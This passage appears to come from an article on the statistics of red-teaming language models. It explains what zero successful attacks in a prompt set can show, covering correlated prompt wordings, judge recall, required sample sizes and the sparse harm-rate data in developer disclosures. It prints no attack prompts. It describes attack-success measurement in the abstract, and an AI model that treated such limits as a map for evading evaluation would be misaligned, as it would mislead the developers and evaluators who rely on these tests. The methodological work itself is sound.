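Prompts with no failures in the short test also differed in their risk of failure. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the short test to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, then used it to rank the prompts without failures by predicted risk. Among the top tenth of Qwen's prompts, 40.8% failed in the longer test, compared with 16.0% overall. This supports borrowing information from similar prompts rather than giving every zero the same prior.

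### What "no attack succeeded" can mean

In category A, none of the 20 prompts succeeded after the update. If the prompts are independent, the developer can claim that the success rate on new prompts is below 14%. If the wordings of each request could be perfectly correlated, the developer can only claim a rate below 45%, because the 20 prompts cover just five requests. The 20 failures from before the update don't justify a lower limit, because they came from an older version of the model and the same five requests.

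A result with no successes is also limited evidence of improvement. Kaur measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Category C had a 10% success rate before the update. If that was the true rate and the update halved it, 20 independent prompts would be (0.95/0.90)^20 = 2.9 times as likely to produce no successes as if the update had done nothing. If there were only five independent requests, and every wording of a request gave the same result, the ratio would be only 1.3.

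The limit also depends on the judge's recall. Broadwater and Broadwater measured that their judge recognised 76% of real failures. At that recall, a limit of 13.9% on detected successes becomes 13.9/0.76 = 18% for actual successes.

Adding requests lowers the limit more reliably than adding wordings. Twenty requests with one wording each would have supported the 13.9% limit without any assumption about ρ. Claiming a rate below 5% requires 59 independent requests with no successes, and claiming a rate below 1% requires 299. Kaur calculates that if the true rate were one in a thousand, even 520 independent prompts would produce no successes 59% of the time.

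Kaur argues that when a human expert adapts each attempt to the last reply, the whole campaign is one independent trial. A hundred failed attempts by one person in one session then count as 0 of 1, which gives an exact upper limit of 95% on the success rate.

Developers rarely publish enough to calculate any of these limits. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a single response is harmful. In a preliminary review of nine published disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator,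 and none of the nine included information about dependence.
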